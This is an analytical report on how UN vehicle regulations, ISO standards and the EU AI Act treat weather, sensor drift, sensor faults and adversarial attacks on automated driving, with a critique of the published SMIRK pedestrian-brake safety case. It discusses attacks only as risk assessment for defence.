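An approval authority must decide whether a car may go on sale before anyone knows how its sensors will age or which attacks people will invent. UN regulations, ISO standards and EU law shape the evidence a manufacturer prepares for that decision. They deal explicitly with bad weather, worn sensors and attacks on a car's electronics. Manufacturers mostly have to infer their duties from more general wording for problems such as a tilted camera or a stop sign with a sticker on it.

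UN vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them, where a new type of vehicle needs approval before sale. ISO standards are voluntary, although authorities and customers often expect manufacturers to follow them.

### Automated lane keeping under Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake without the driver's supervision on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. The original version limited speed to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023. The regulation does not apply to Tesla's FSD, which needs a supervising driver.

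For input variance, paragraph 7.1.5 requires the system to "detect and compensate for environmental conditions that reduce the detection range". It can do this by blocking activation, handing control back to the driver or slowing the vehicle.

The regulation also requires a system approved for 60 km/h to detect objects at least 46 metres ahead, and one approved for 130 km/h at least 150 metres ahead. These distances assume braking at 5 m/s². At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the car needs 36.1² / (2 × 5) = 130 metres to stop, which leaves 20 metres, or about half a second, to react.

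Paragraph 5.2.4 requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed the system operates at. If fog reduces the detection range to 60 metres, as in the Tesla example, the regulation's distances correspond to a speed of 80 km/h. A lane-keeping system driving at 108 km/h would therefore have to slow down by itself, and even more on a slippery road.

The evidence for fog may consist largely of documents. Track tests take place in conditions that allow the system to start. For conditions the authority does not test, the manufacturer has to show in an audit that the car remains safe. The audit also requires a comparison with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Good results in clear weather therefore can't offset poor results in fog, as they could in a benchmark average.

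Paragraph 7.1.6 requires manufacturers to show that "wear and ageing" will not reduce sensors' detection ranges below the required minimum. This requirement applies for as long as the function is available on the vehicle, so it covers a 15-year-old car whose owner can still switch on lane keeping. The regulation does not specify a method, so a manufacturer could age sensors artificially in a climate chamber or measure the range of sensors taken from old cars.

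Paragraph 5.1.6 requires continuous self-checks. In its example, the car confirms that it has detected an object at the declared distance at least once since it started. A clouded camera would probably fail this check, but a camera that has turned by one degree could pass. It would still detect a car 150 metres ahead but place it 2.6 metres to the side, possibly in the wrong lane.

Annex 4 requires manufacturers to state critical installation specifications, such as tolerances on a sensor's angle, but not to show how the angle changes in service. A duty to test for misalignment has to be inferred from more general provisions, such as paragraph 5.1.9, which requires a process to manage safety over the system's lifetime. The curve R(θ) and a measured drift rate would be suitable evidence.

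The provisions on sensor faults are more concrete. If the system detects a failure that keeps it from meeting the regulation, it must immediately ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system brings the car to a controlled stop, which normally starts at least 10 seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in that time, so the remaining sensors have to be good enough for the system to keep driving. After a severe failure, the stop may begin at once.

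The approval authority must check how the system responds to a simulated fault in at least one unit, but it does not check several simultaneous failures. The authority could still test a faulty radar in fog, because fog is not a failure.

Paragraph 9.1 states that the system's effectiveness "shall not be adversely affected by cyber-attacks, cyber threats and vulnerabilities". Manufacturers demonstrate this by complying with Regulation 155. The safety analysis in Annex 4 must also cover cyberattacks and deliberate tampering, and manufacturers must maintain effective communication between their safety and cybersecurity departments.

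The car's data recorder stores whether a takeover request followed a system failure or an unplanned event, which can include bad weather. It has no separate entry for a suspected attack.

These paragraphs appear to be current. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a running list of amendments, summarises four later supplements, which mainly concern data recording, references to other regulations, electromagnetic interference and lane changes. None of the summaries mentions a change to the provisions on weather, ageing or cyberattacks. The proposals listed for a May 2026 meeting deal with approval procedures and incident reports (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

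### The safety case in the new regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as Regulation 185. Regulation 157 entered into force about seven months after adoption, and the same interval would bring Regulation 185 into force in January 2027.

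The new regulation requires a safety case. According to a March session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, and more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use.

A parallel global technical regulation, put to a vote at the same June session, is meant for countries with other certification regimes, such as the United States. The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The safety case must show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the draft does not prescribe a single performance metric.

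With this approach, developers can't simply tune a system to a few known tests, but much depends on which questions the assessor thinks to ask. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes guidance on operational design domains and on normal, critical and failure situations. Fog and broken sensors fit easily into these categories.

The published summaries do not mention sensor drift or adversarial perturbations, so a duty to address each of the three sources specifically is an inference. The inference is fairly strong, because a manufacturer could hardly show that a car is safe throughout its life while assuming that its sensors never drift (θ = θ₀) and that their inputs are never adversarially perturbed (δ = 0).

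A proposed supplement in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would also exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation from Regulation 157. For those cars, the duty to provide evidence on ageing sensors would have to come from the new regulation instead of paragraph 7.1.6 of Regulation 157.

### Detailed duties under the ISO standards

ISO 21448 has the most detailed process for input variance. Developers identify weaknesses in the intended function and the triggering conditions that could expose them. They improve the function or restrict its operational design domain. They also test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. After release, they keep looking for new triggering conditions.

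An annex to the standard shows how to derive a test target from an acceptable rate of harm. For a car that sometimes brakes hard for no reason, the calculation is

R = A / (P_E · P_C · P_S)

where R is the highest acceptable rate of false braking and A the acceptable rate of injuries. P_E is the chance that another car is following closely, P_C the chance that its driver then cannot avoid a collision, and P_S the chance that the collision causes an injury.

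With invented values of 10⁻⁸ per hour for A and 5%, 10% and 1% for the three probabilities, R is 0.0002 per hour, or one false braking in 5,000 hours. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 15,000 hours without a false braking to support this rate at 95% confidence. The method works for glare and fog, which occur at measurable rates, but not for an attacker who can cause the event at will.

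ISO 26262 covers sensor faults. Developers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how well people can control it. These ratings usually give a safety level from A to D. For hazards at level D, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. A million cars each driven for 400 hours a year would then have fewer than four such failures a year. The evidence includes an analysis of possible failures and tests that inject faults to check the mechanisms that should detect them.

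Drift does not fit this calculation well because engineers usually assume a constant failure rate over a component's service life, whereas misalignment can become more likely every year. A team may treat drift as a fault under ISO 26262 or as an insufficiency under ISO 21448. In either case, it can reasonably infer from the standard's general requirements that it should run a test that increases the misalignment step by step.

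ISO/SAE 21434 requires a threat analysis, security goals for the risks that need reducing, evidence that the countermeasures work, and monitoring for new vulnerabilities. It does not set an acceptable success rate for attacks on a model. The standard is voluntary but influences approvals. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, published by the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, states that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely to the standard.

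ISO/PAS 8800 covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults in a vehicle's AI elements. Under it, developers derive safety requirements, manage the data used to train and test the elements, and build an argument that the elements are safe enough. ISO has marked the document for revision. It sells the full text, so public claims about the details are based on the free preview and on papers that use the document.

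The battery study by Skoglund and colleagues follows the ISO/PAS 8800 process but tests only sudden faults in the input data. Asking for evidence on weather and drift too is reasonable given the specification's broad scope, though this is an inference. The case for adversarial tests is weaker because the stated scope doesn't mention attackers.

Regulation 157 requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and able to relate them to ISO/SAE 21434, but it does not require manufacturers to follow any of these standards. Manufacturers may use other methods, but should expect to explain them to an assessor who knows the standards.

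### A threat analysis for one altered stop sign

The threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434 can be applied to an attack by Wang and colleagues, who hid a stop sign from one of the four production cars they tested. The ratings below are illustrative.

The analysis starts with what needs protection, here the correct recognition of stop signs. The damage would be a collision after the car enters a junction without stopping. The threat is that someone adds a pattern to the sign so that the car does not recognise it. The attacker designs the pattern using a public detector, tries it on a car of the target model and sticks it on a real sign.

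The next step is to rate how feasible the attack is. One scheme in the standard's annexes gives points for the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment an attack requires, so a lower total means an easier attack.

| Factor | Designing a new pattern | Copying a known pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layperson: 0 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
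| Access to the target | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised, including a test car: 4 | Standard printer: 0 |
| **Total** | **15: medium feasibility** | **1: high feasibility** |

The third step combines feasibility with impact. A collision at a junction can kill someone, so the impact is severe. In the standard's example matrix, where risk runs from 1 to 5, designing a new pattern rates 4 and copying a known one rates 5. Publishing a working pattern therefore raises the risk, even though the car has not changed.

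The result depends heavily on the time estimate. If the team believes that designing a pattern takes up to six months instead of one, the time score rises from 4 to 17 and the total from 15 to 28. That lowers the feasibility rating to very low and the risk to 2. The results of Wang and colleagues support the shorter estimate, because both successful patterns were made with published methods and public detectors. But that evidence comes from one car, so the team should record how uncertain it is.

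The team then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. It could reduce the risk by comparing detected signs with a map, then check the result by searching for new patterns with this defence in place. The map would not help with a temporary sign, so the team would have to rate that case separately. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer could look for places where several cars miss the same mapped sign.

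### Whether Regulation 155 covers the sign

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current consolidated text in the Official Journal of the European Union, does not mention altered traffic signs. It defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", but a sticker on a sign changes neither the camera nor the software.

Annex 5 lists threats that manufacturers must consider. Entry 4.1 covers forged messages, including those from positioning satellites. Entry 16.3 covers "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", which fits lidar spoofing fairly well. Entry 32.1 concerns physical manipulation of the car's own systems, and its example is a magnet used on a gearbox sensor. It includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, but this could describe a sticker on a sign only loosely. The supplement listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN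 R155* (2023) improved the explanations and examples for spoofing threats, but the consolidated text still has no entry for signs.

The best argument for including altered road signs rests on paragraph 7.3.3, which requires an exhaustive risk assessment covering the listed threats and "any other relevant risk". Researchers have shown that an altered sign can disable a safety-related function in a production car, so the risk seems relevant. A manufacturer could reply that this paragraph cannot extend a regulation on electronics to road signs.

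Including the sign seems the better reading, but this is an inference. Lidar interference has a firmer legal basis, because an authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered the listed threats. Including the sign also makes it less likely to go untested. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so if the security team rejects the sign too, it may not be tested by any team. Regulation 157 requires communication between departments, which should prevent this.

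The defence that Regulation 155 suggests for a listed threat may not be suitable. For entry 16.3, it suggests security controls for systems with remote access, which do little against a laser aimed at a lidar. Paragraph 7.3.4 requires another appropriate measure if the suggested one is insufficient. One option would be to compare the lidar's data with data from a camera or radar.

The manufacturer must test its security measures before approval. The authority then tests a sample of them, focusing on risks that the assessment rated high. The time estimate in the threat analysis can therefore affect whether the authority tests the altered sign.

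UN Regulation 155 also requires the manufacturer to report on new attacks at least once a year and confirm that its defences still work. Yearly reporting suits attacks that change over time, such as those on the XT32 lidar, whose protection researchers overcame within two years. All new cars in the EU have had to comply with the regulation since July 2024.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act refers to adversarial perturbations more directly. Article 15 sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, and covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs.

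Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies that may occur within the system or the environment". This clearly covers a stuck sensor. Whether it covers ordinary fog is less certain, since fog is not an error or a fault, but a system that fails in foreseeable fog would hardly meet the article's general requirement of robustness. Paragraph 1 does not mention drift, but it supports testing for it by requiring consistent performance throughout the system's life.

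Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the Act calls adversarial examples. An altered road sign fits this description even if nobody touches the car's electronics.

However, Article 15 does not apply directly to the safety-related AI in type-approved cars. The Act lists vehicle approval laws in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) excludes high-risk systems in products covered by those laws from most of the Act. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain further rules under the vehicle laws. Article 15 can therefore influence future approval rules, but a manufacturer does not currently have to prove compliance with it to get a car approved.

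The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are also drafting prEN 18282, a standard meant to help AI developers meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements. Its use would be voluntary even after publication, but carmakers could use it to prepare for later vehicle rules.

### Requirements by source

In the table, "explicit" means the text names the source or a clear example of it, and "inferred" means the duty follows from more general wording. The UN regulations are binding only in countries that apply them.

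| Source | Text | Status | Evidence expected | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input variance | Regulation 157, 7.1.5 | Binding | Strategies for reduced detection range, comparison with manual driving in each relevant scenario | Explicit |
| Input variance | ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Triggering conditions, test targets and results, monitoring after release | Explicit |
| Sensor drift: loss of range | Regulation 157, 7.1.6 | Binding | Proof of sufficient range over the system's lifetime | Explicit |
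| Sensor drift: misalignment | Regulation 157, 5.1.9 and Annex 4 | Binding | Installation tolerances (explicit), effect of movement in service | Inferred |
| Sensor drift: misalignment | ISO 21448 or ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Step-by-step misalignment test, measured drift rate | Inferred |
| Sensor fault | Regulation 157, 5.4.2.3 and Annex 4 | Binding | Response to a simulated fault in at least one unit | Explicit |
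| Sensor fault | ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Failure analysis, hardware failure rates, fault injection | Explicit |
| Adversarial perturbation: sensor interference | Regulation 155, Annex 5, entry 16.3 | Binding | Risk assessment, countermeasures, tests, yearly reports | Explicit |
| Adversarial perturbation: altered sign | Regulation 155, 7.3.3 | Binding | The same evidence, applied to the sign | Inferred |
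| Adversarial perturbation | ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | Threat analysis, security goals, tests of countermeasures | Explicit for attacks on electronics, inferred for signs |
| All three sources and faults | Regulation 185 | Adopted in June 2026, binding once in force | Safety case, safety management system, monitoring in use | Explicit for the safety case, inferred for each source |
| All three sources and faults | ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, marked for revision | Safety requirements for AI elements, data management, safety argument | Explicit for hardware faults, otherwise inferred |
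| Faults and adversarial perturbations | EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not directly binding on safety-related AI in type-approved cars | Resilience to faults, measures against adversarial examples | Explicit, but reaches cars only through later vehicle rules |
| Adversarial perturbation | prEN 18282 | Draft, voluntary | Cybersecurity measures for AI systems | Inferred for cars |

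## The published safety case of a pedestrian emergency brake

Regulation 185 will require a safety case for driverless cars, but complete public examples are rare. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. They tested some kinds of input variance and stated assumptions that excluded bad weather, sensor dirt and attacks. They did not mention misaligned sensors.

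### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK has a radar and a forward-facing camera. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5s searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. Simple rules then reject impossible cases, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the object passes every stage, and it always brakes at full force.

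The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image (here to 1,024 numbers) and then rebuilds it. The rebuilt image is less accurate when the original differs from the images used in training. SMIRK rejects an object if the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, and then ignores it for the rest of the encounter. The check is unreliable at close range, so SMIRK skips it for objects less than 10 metres away.

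The design prioritizes avoiding false braking. Borg and colleagues reason that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but can't counteract sudden full braking. This reasoning is defensible for a driver aid, although an emergency brake matters most when the driver isn't paying attention. The design also means that drift, a fault or an attack can prevent braking by disturbing a single stage.

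The operational design domain is deliberately minimal: a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

Borg and colleagues simulated 4,928 scenes with eight human figures and 100 with geometric shapes. They trained the detector on three of the human figures and a cylinder. They held back a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid for the final verification, which engineers from another company ran. The detector was therefore tested on figures and shapes absent from its training data, but in the same simulated surroundings, which barely vary apart from moving clouds.

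### Requirements and results

The table gives the main results on the verification data.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m: at least 93% of images | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m: at most 7% of images | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m: at most 0.1 per 100 images | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m: at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

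SMIRK also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm and process ten images a second. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm, and its slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all the requirements, but the fourth row contradicts this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the test used a limit of 3%. The complete component had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it passed the test without meeting the requirement as written. Either limit may be a mistake, and an assessor would need to know which one applies and why.

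The pedestrian detector meets the limit on false detections only with the anomaly detector, which also makes it miss more pedestrians. False detections within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23, while misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. About 92% of the additional misses over all distances involve the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. Misses of him rose from 54 to 2,600, or about 3.8% of his images, compared with 0.13% for the businesswoman. The anomaly detector apparently treats him as unfamiliar. He does differ from the training data, but the car should still brake for him. Borg and colleagues discuss the pedestrian detector's weaker results for distant children, but not the higher miss rate for the construction worker.

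The 93% threshold comes from an example in the guidance for AMLAS, the method used to build the safety case, not from an acceptable rate of injuries. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) finds a related gap in ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Without that conversion, a detector can meet its threshold and still not be safe enough.

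The researchers also tested the complete system in 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes. They selected the 25 from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once, then repeated all 38 scenarios with the numerical values changed by up to 10%. SMIRK braked in every pedestrian scenario and never for a shape. Two of the original 25 still ended in a collision, because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The runs were not a random sample of encounters. If they had been, 50 runs without a failure to brake would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 6%.

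### From the top claim to the evidence

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) as a template for arguing that a learned component is safe. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and together call for 34 documents, data sets and other items. Developers draw the argument as a diagram, splitting each claim into narrower ones until evidence can support them directly.

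In SMIRK's case, the main line of argument runs as follows, with the labels from the diagrams:

1. The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it within the operational design domain (G1.1, the top claim).
2. Two requirements capture what this means: recognise pedestrians on a collision course, and reject input unlike the training data (S2.1).
3. The trained model meets both on the verification data (G5.3), as the test results show (G5.4).
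4. The component also meets them once installed in the car (G6.1), both in the defined scenarios (G6.2) and throughout operation (G6.3).

G6.3 has the weakest support. It covers a period in which a real camera would age and move, but all the tests used a camera in its original state. Borg and colleagues argue that the anomaly detector will catch erroneous input and that SMIRK will respond acceptably by leaving the braking to the driver. They describe no test of this with a tilted, dirty or failing camera.

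An early version of the anomaly detector examined the whole image and showed promise at recognising nightfall and heavy fog. It couldn't reject the geometric shapes, so the team restricted it to the area around the detected object. As a result, the final version has not been shown to recognise that the car has left its domain. It also runs only after SMIRK has detected a pedestrian, so it can't help if fog hides the pedestrian completely. Because SMIRK has no user interface, a driver would not learn that the brake had stopped working.

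### Tested, excluded or not mentioned

The passages below settle how the safety case treats each source. "Ego" is the car that carries SMIRK.

| Source | Treatment | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Input variance: pedestrian's appearance, speed, direction and distance | Tested | The component must work "in all situations Ego may encounter within the defined ODD" |
| Input variance: bad weather, darkness, low sun | Excluded | "Clear daytime weather with overhead sun" |
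| Sensor drift: dirt | Excluded | "No particulate matter leading to dirt on the sensors" |
| Sensor drift: misalignment and ageing | Not mentioned | Closest passage: data must assume "sensor positioning representative of the positioning used on the ego car" |
| Sensor fault | Required in the data, no test described | "a range of examples reflecting the effects of identified system failure modes" |
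| Adversarial perturbation | Excluded | ISO 21448 "explicitly excludes antagonistic attacks, thus we do not discuss any security concerns" |

Stating the exclusions openly is good practice, and they are reasonable for a demonstrator whose developers say nobody should use it in a real vehicle. In a real car, excluding fog works only if the car detects the fog or the driver notices it. Excluding dirt is harder to defend, because a lens can get dirty during a drive.

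The lack of a claim about misalignment is the most serious gap, because no assumption alerts the reader to it. SMIRK's requirements suggest a limit. If the detector's largest position error is 12.8 cm and the total may not exceed 50 cm, misalignment may add up to 37.2 cm. At 80 metres, this corresponds to a yaw error of arctan(0.372 / 80) ≈ 0.27 degrees.

### Claims that would fill the gaps

A real car with SMIRK's design would need at least the following claims. The 1% and the 0.2 seconds are invented.

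| Source | Claim | Evidence needed | Event that makes the claim invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input variance inside the domain | For each type of pedestrian, the car fails to brake in at most 1% of encounters | About 300 independent encounters per type without a failure, in conditions representative of real roads | A wider domain, or a type of pedestrian missing from the tests |
| Input variance at the edge of the domain, and dirt | The car detects fog, darkness, low sun or a dirty lens and warns the driver that the brake is unavailable | Image sequences with a known onset, with counts of misses and false alarms | A new anomaly detector, threshold or windscreen |
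| Sensor drift | The camera stays within 0.27 degrees of its calibrated yaw angle, or the car switches the brake off and warns the driver | A step-by-step misalignment test, and drift rates from cars in service | A new sensor supplier or bracket, or a fleet older than the cars measured |
| Sensor fault | The car detects a frozen, missing or delayed signal within 0.2 seconds and warns the driver | Fault injection into the camera and the radar | New sensor electronics or a new data connection |
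| Adversarial perturbation | No known attack within the stated budget prevents braking or causes false braking | A search by testers with full knowledge of the system, including its defences, and a threat analysis | A newly published attack, a leaked model or a better search method |

Retraining the detector would mean checking most of these claims again. The drift claim also stops being valid as the fleet ages, even without retraining. If the manufacturer measured drift on cars up to five years old, the evidence no longer covers the whole fleet once the oldest car turns six.

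The last column is useful only if someone watches for the events. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue that field evidence against a development assumption must trigger a new assessment if the assumption led developers to underestimate the risk. In severe cases, the manufacturer should be able to ground the fleet until it has dealt with the problem. A manufacturer can respond much faster if each assumption already has a named event and a person responsible for it. The purchasing department would then know, for example, that switching to a cheaper camera means reassessing the drift claim.

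### Safety-case work since SMIRK

Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, includes such doubts in the argument as *defeaters*, which are explicit reasons why a claim might be false. Developers must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. For SMIRK, "the camera has moved since calibration" would be a defeater of G6.3, and it would stay visibly open until someone supplied the misalignment test.

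Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, apply Assurance 2.0 to a driving system from the British company Wayve, in which a single neural network performs the whole driving task. They criticise AMLAS for focusing on development. The criticism applies to SMIRK, since drift and new attacks mostly appear after release.

Chen and colleagues aim to make a safety case complete by dividing it into at least 150 parts, according to development phase, the steps within each phase, and six factors such as people, methods and materials. But a case can be complete in this sense and still omit a cause of failure. The factor "environment", for example, mainly covers the organisation and its policies, not the weather. Much of the evidence in their worked examples is staff CVs and audit reports, which can show that competent people followed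 a process but not how a tilted camera affects the car. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their qualitative criteria are insufficient for complex evidence.

Papers that apply ISO/PAS 8800 come closer to a division by cause. Abbaspour and colleagues derive their drift requirements from a list of ways the AI system could prove inadequate, a step that would probably have exposed SMIRK's missing claim. In their method, developers tighten the requirements and test again if the measured risk is above the target. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) constructs a safety argument for language models in vehicles and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and for ISO 21448 incomplete for such models. A developer who follows ISO/PAS 8800 may therefore still have to devise some of the evidence.

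### Attacks in a quantitative safety case

One objection to including attacks is that a quantitative safety case adds up rates, and an attacker's behaviour has no rate. An attacker may do nothing for years and then strike every day after someone publishes a method, so any probability assigned to an attack would be a guess.

The objection is right about the guess, but not everything in a safety case needs a probability. ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures and deals with design mistakes mainly through required methods and reviews. SMIRK's case also relies partly on document inspections, which have no failure rate. A safety case can cover attacks in a similar way, using a feasibility rating and the results of a search instead of a frequency.

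A developer can also calculate the highest rate of attacks at which the safety case still holds, without predicting how many will occur. Suppose the acceptable rate of injuries from attacks is 10⁻⁸ per hour of driving, and an encounter with an attack injures someone 10% of the time. The claim holds as long as cars encounter attacks less than 10⁻⁸ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ times per hour. For a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, that is 40 encounters a year. The manufacturer can monitor this number, but a low count is little reassurance once a working attack is public, and some attacks will go unnoticed.

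The argument about attacks could go in a separate security case, which the safety case would refer to in a stated assumption. Security specialists could then keep the details of attacks confidential and update their work whenever a new attack appears, but the safety team may never check the assumption. SMIRK has no security argument for its safety case to refer to.

The alternative is to argue safety and security in a single case. Chen and colleagues include threat analysis and risk assessment in the same case as their safety evidence, as part of monitoring after release, although the evidence they list for it is an audit report. Borg and colleagues also see good reasons to consider the two together, and planned to use SMIRK to study adversarial attacks.

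SMIRK's results support combining the two arguments, since teams working on them separately could easily miss two problems. If a security engineer lowered the anomaly detector's threshold to reject more manipulated images, the construction worker's results suggest that it would also reject more real pedestrians. An attacker could also exploit the detector with a pattern that makes a pedestrian look unfamiliar, because SMIRK ignores a rejected object for the rest of the encounter.

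A combined case can still leave the confidential details in a separate security file. Its top claim should be that the failure rate R(θ) stays below its limit for every sensor state the car accepts, and that every known attack within the budget B has either a tested countermeasure or an explicit decision to accept the risk. The claim should not add the numbers for these two conditions together.
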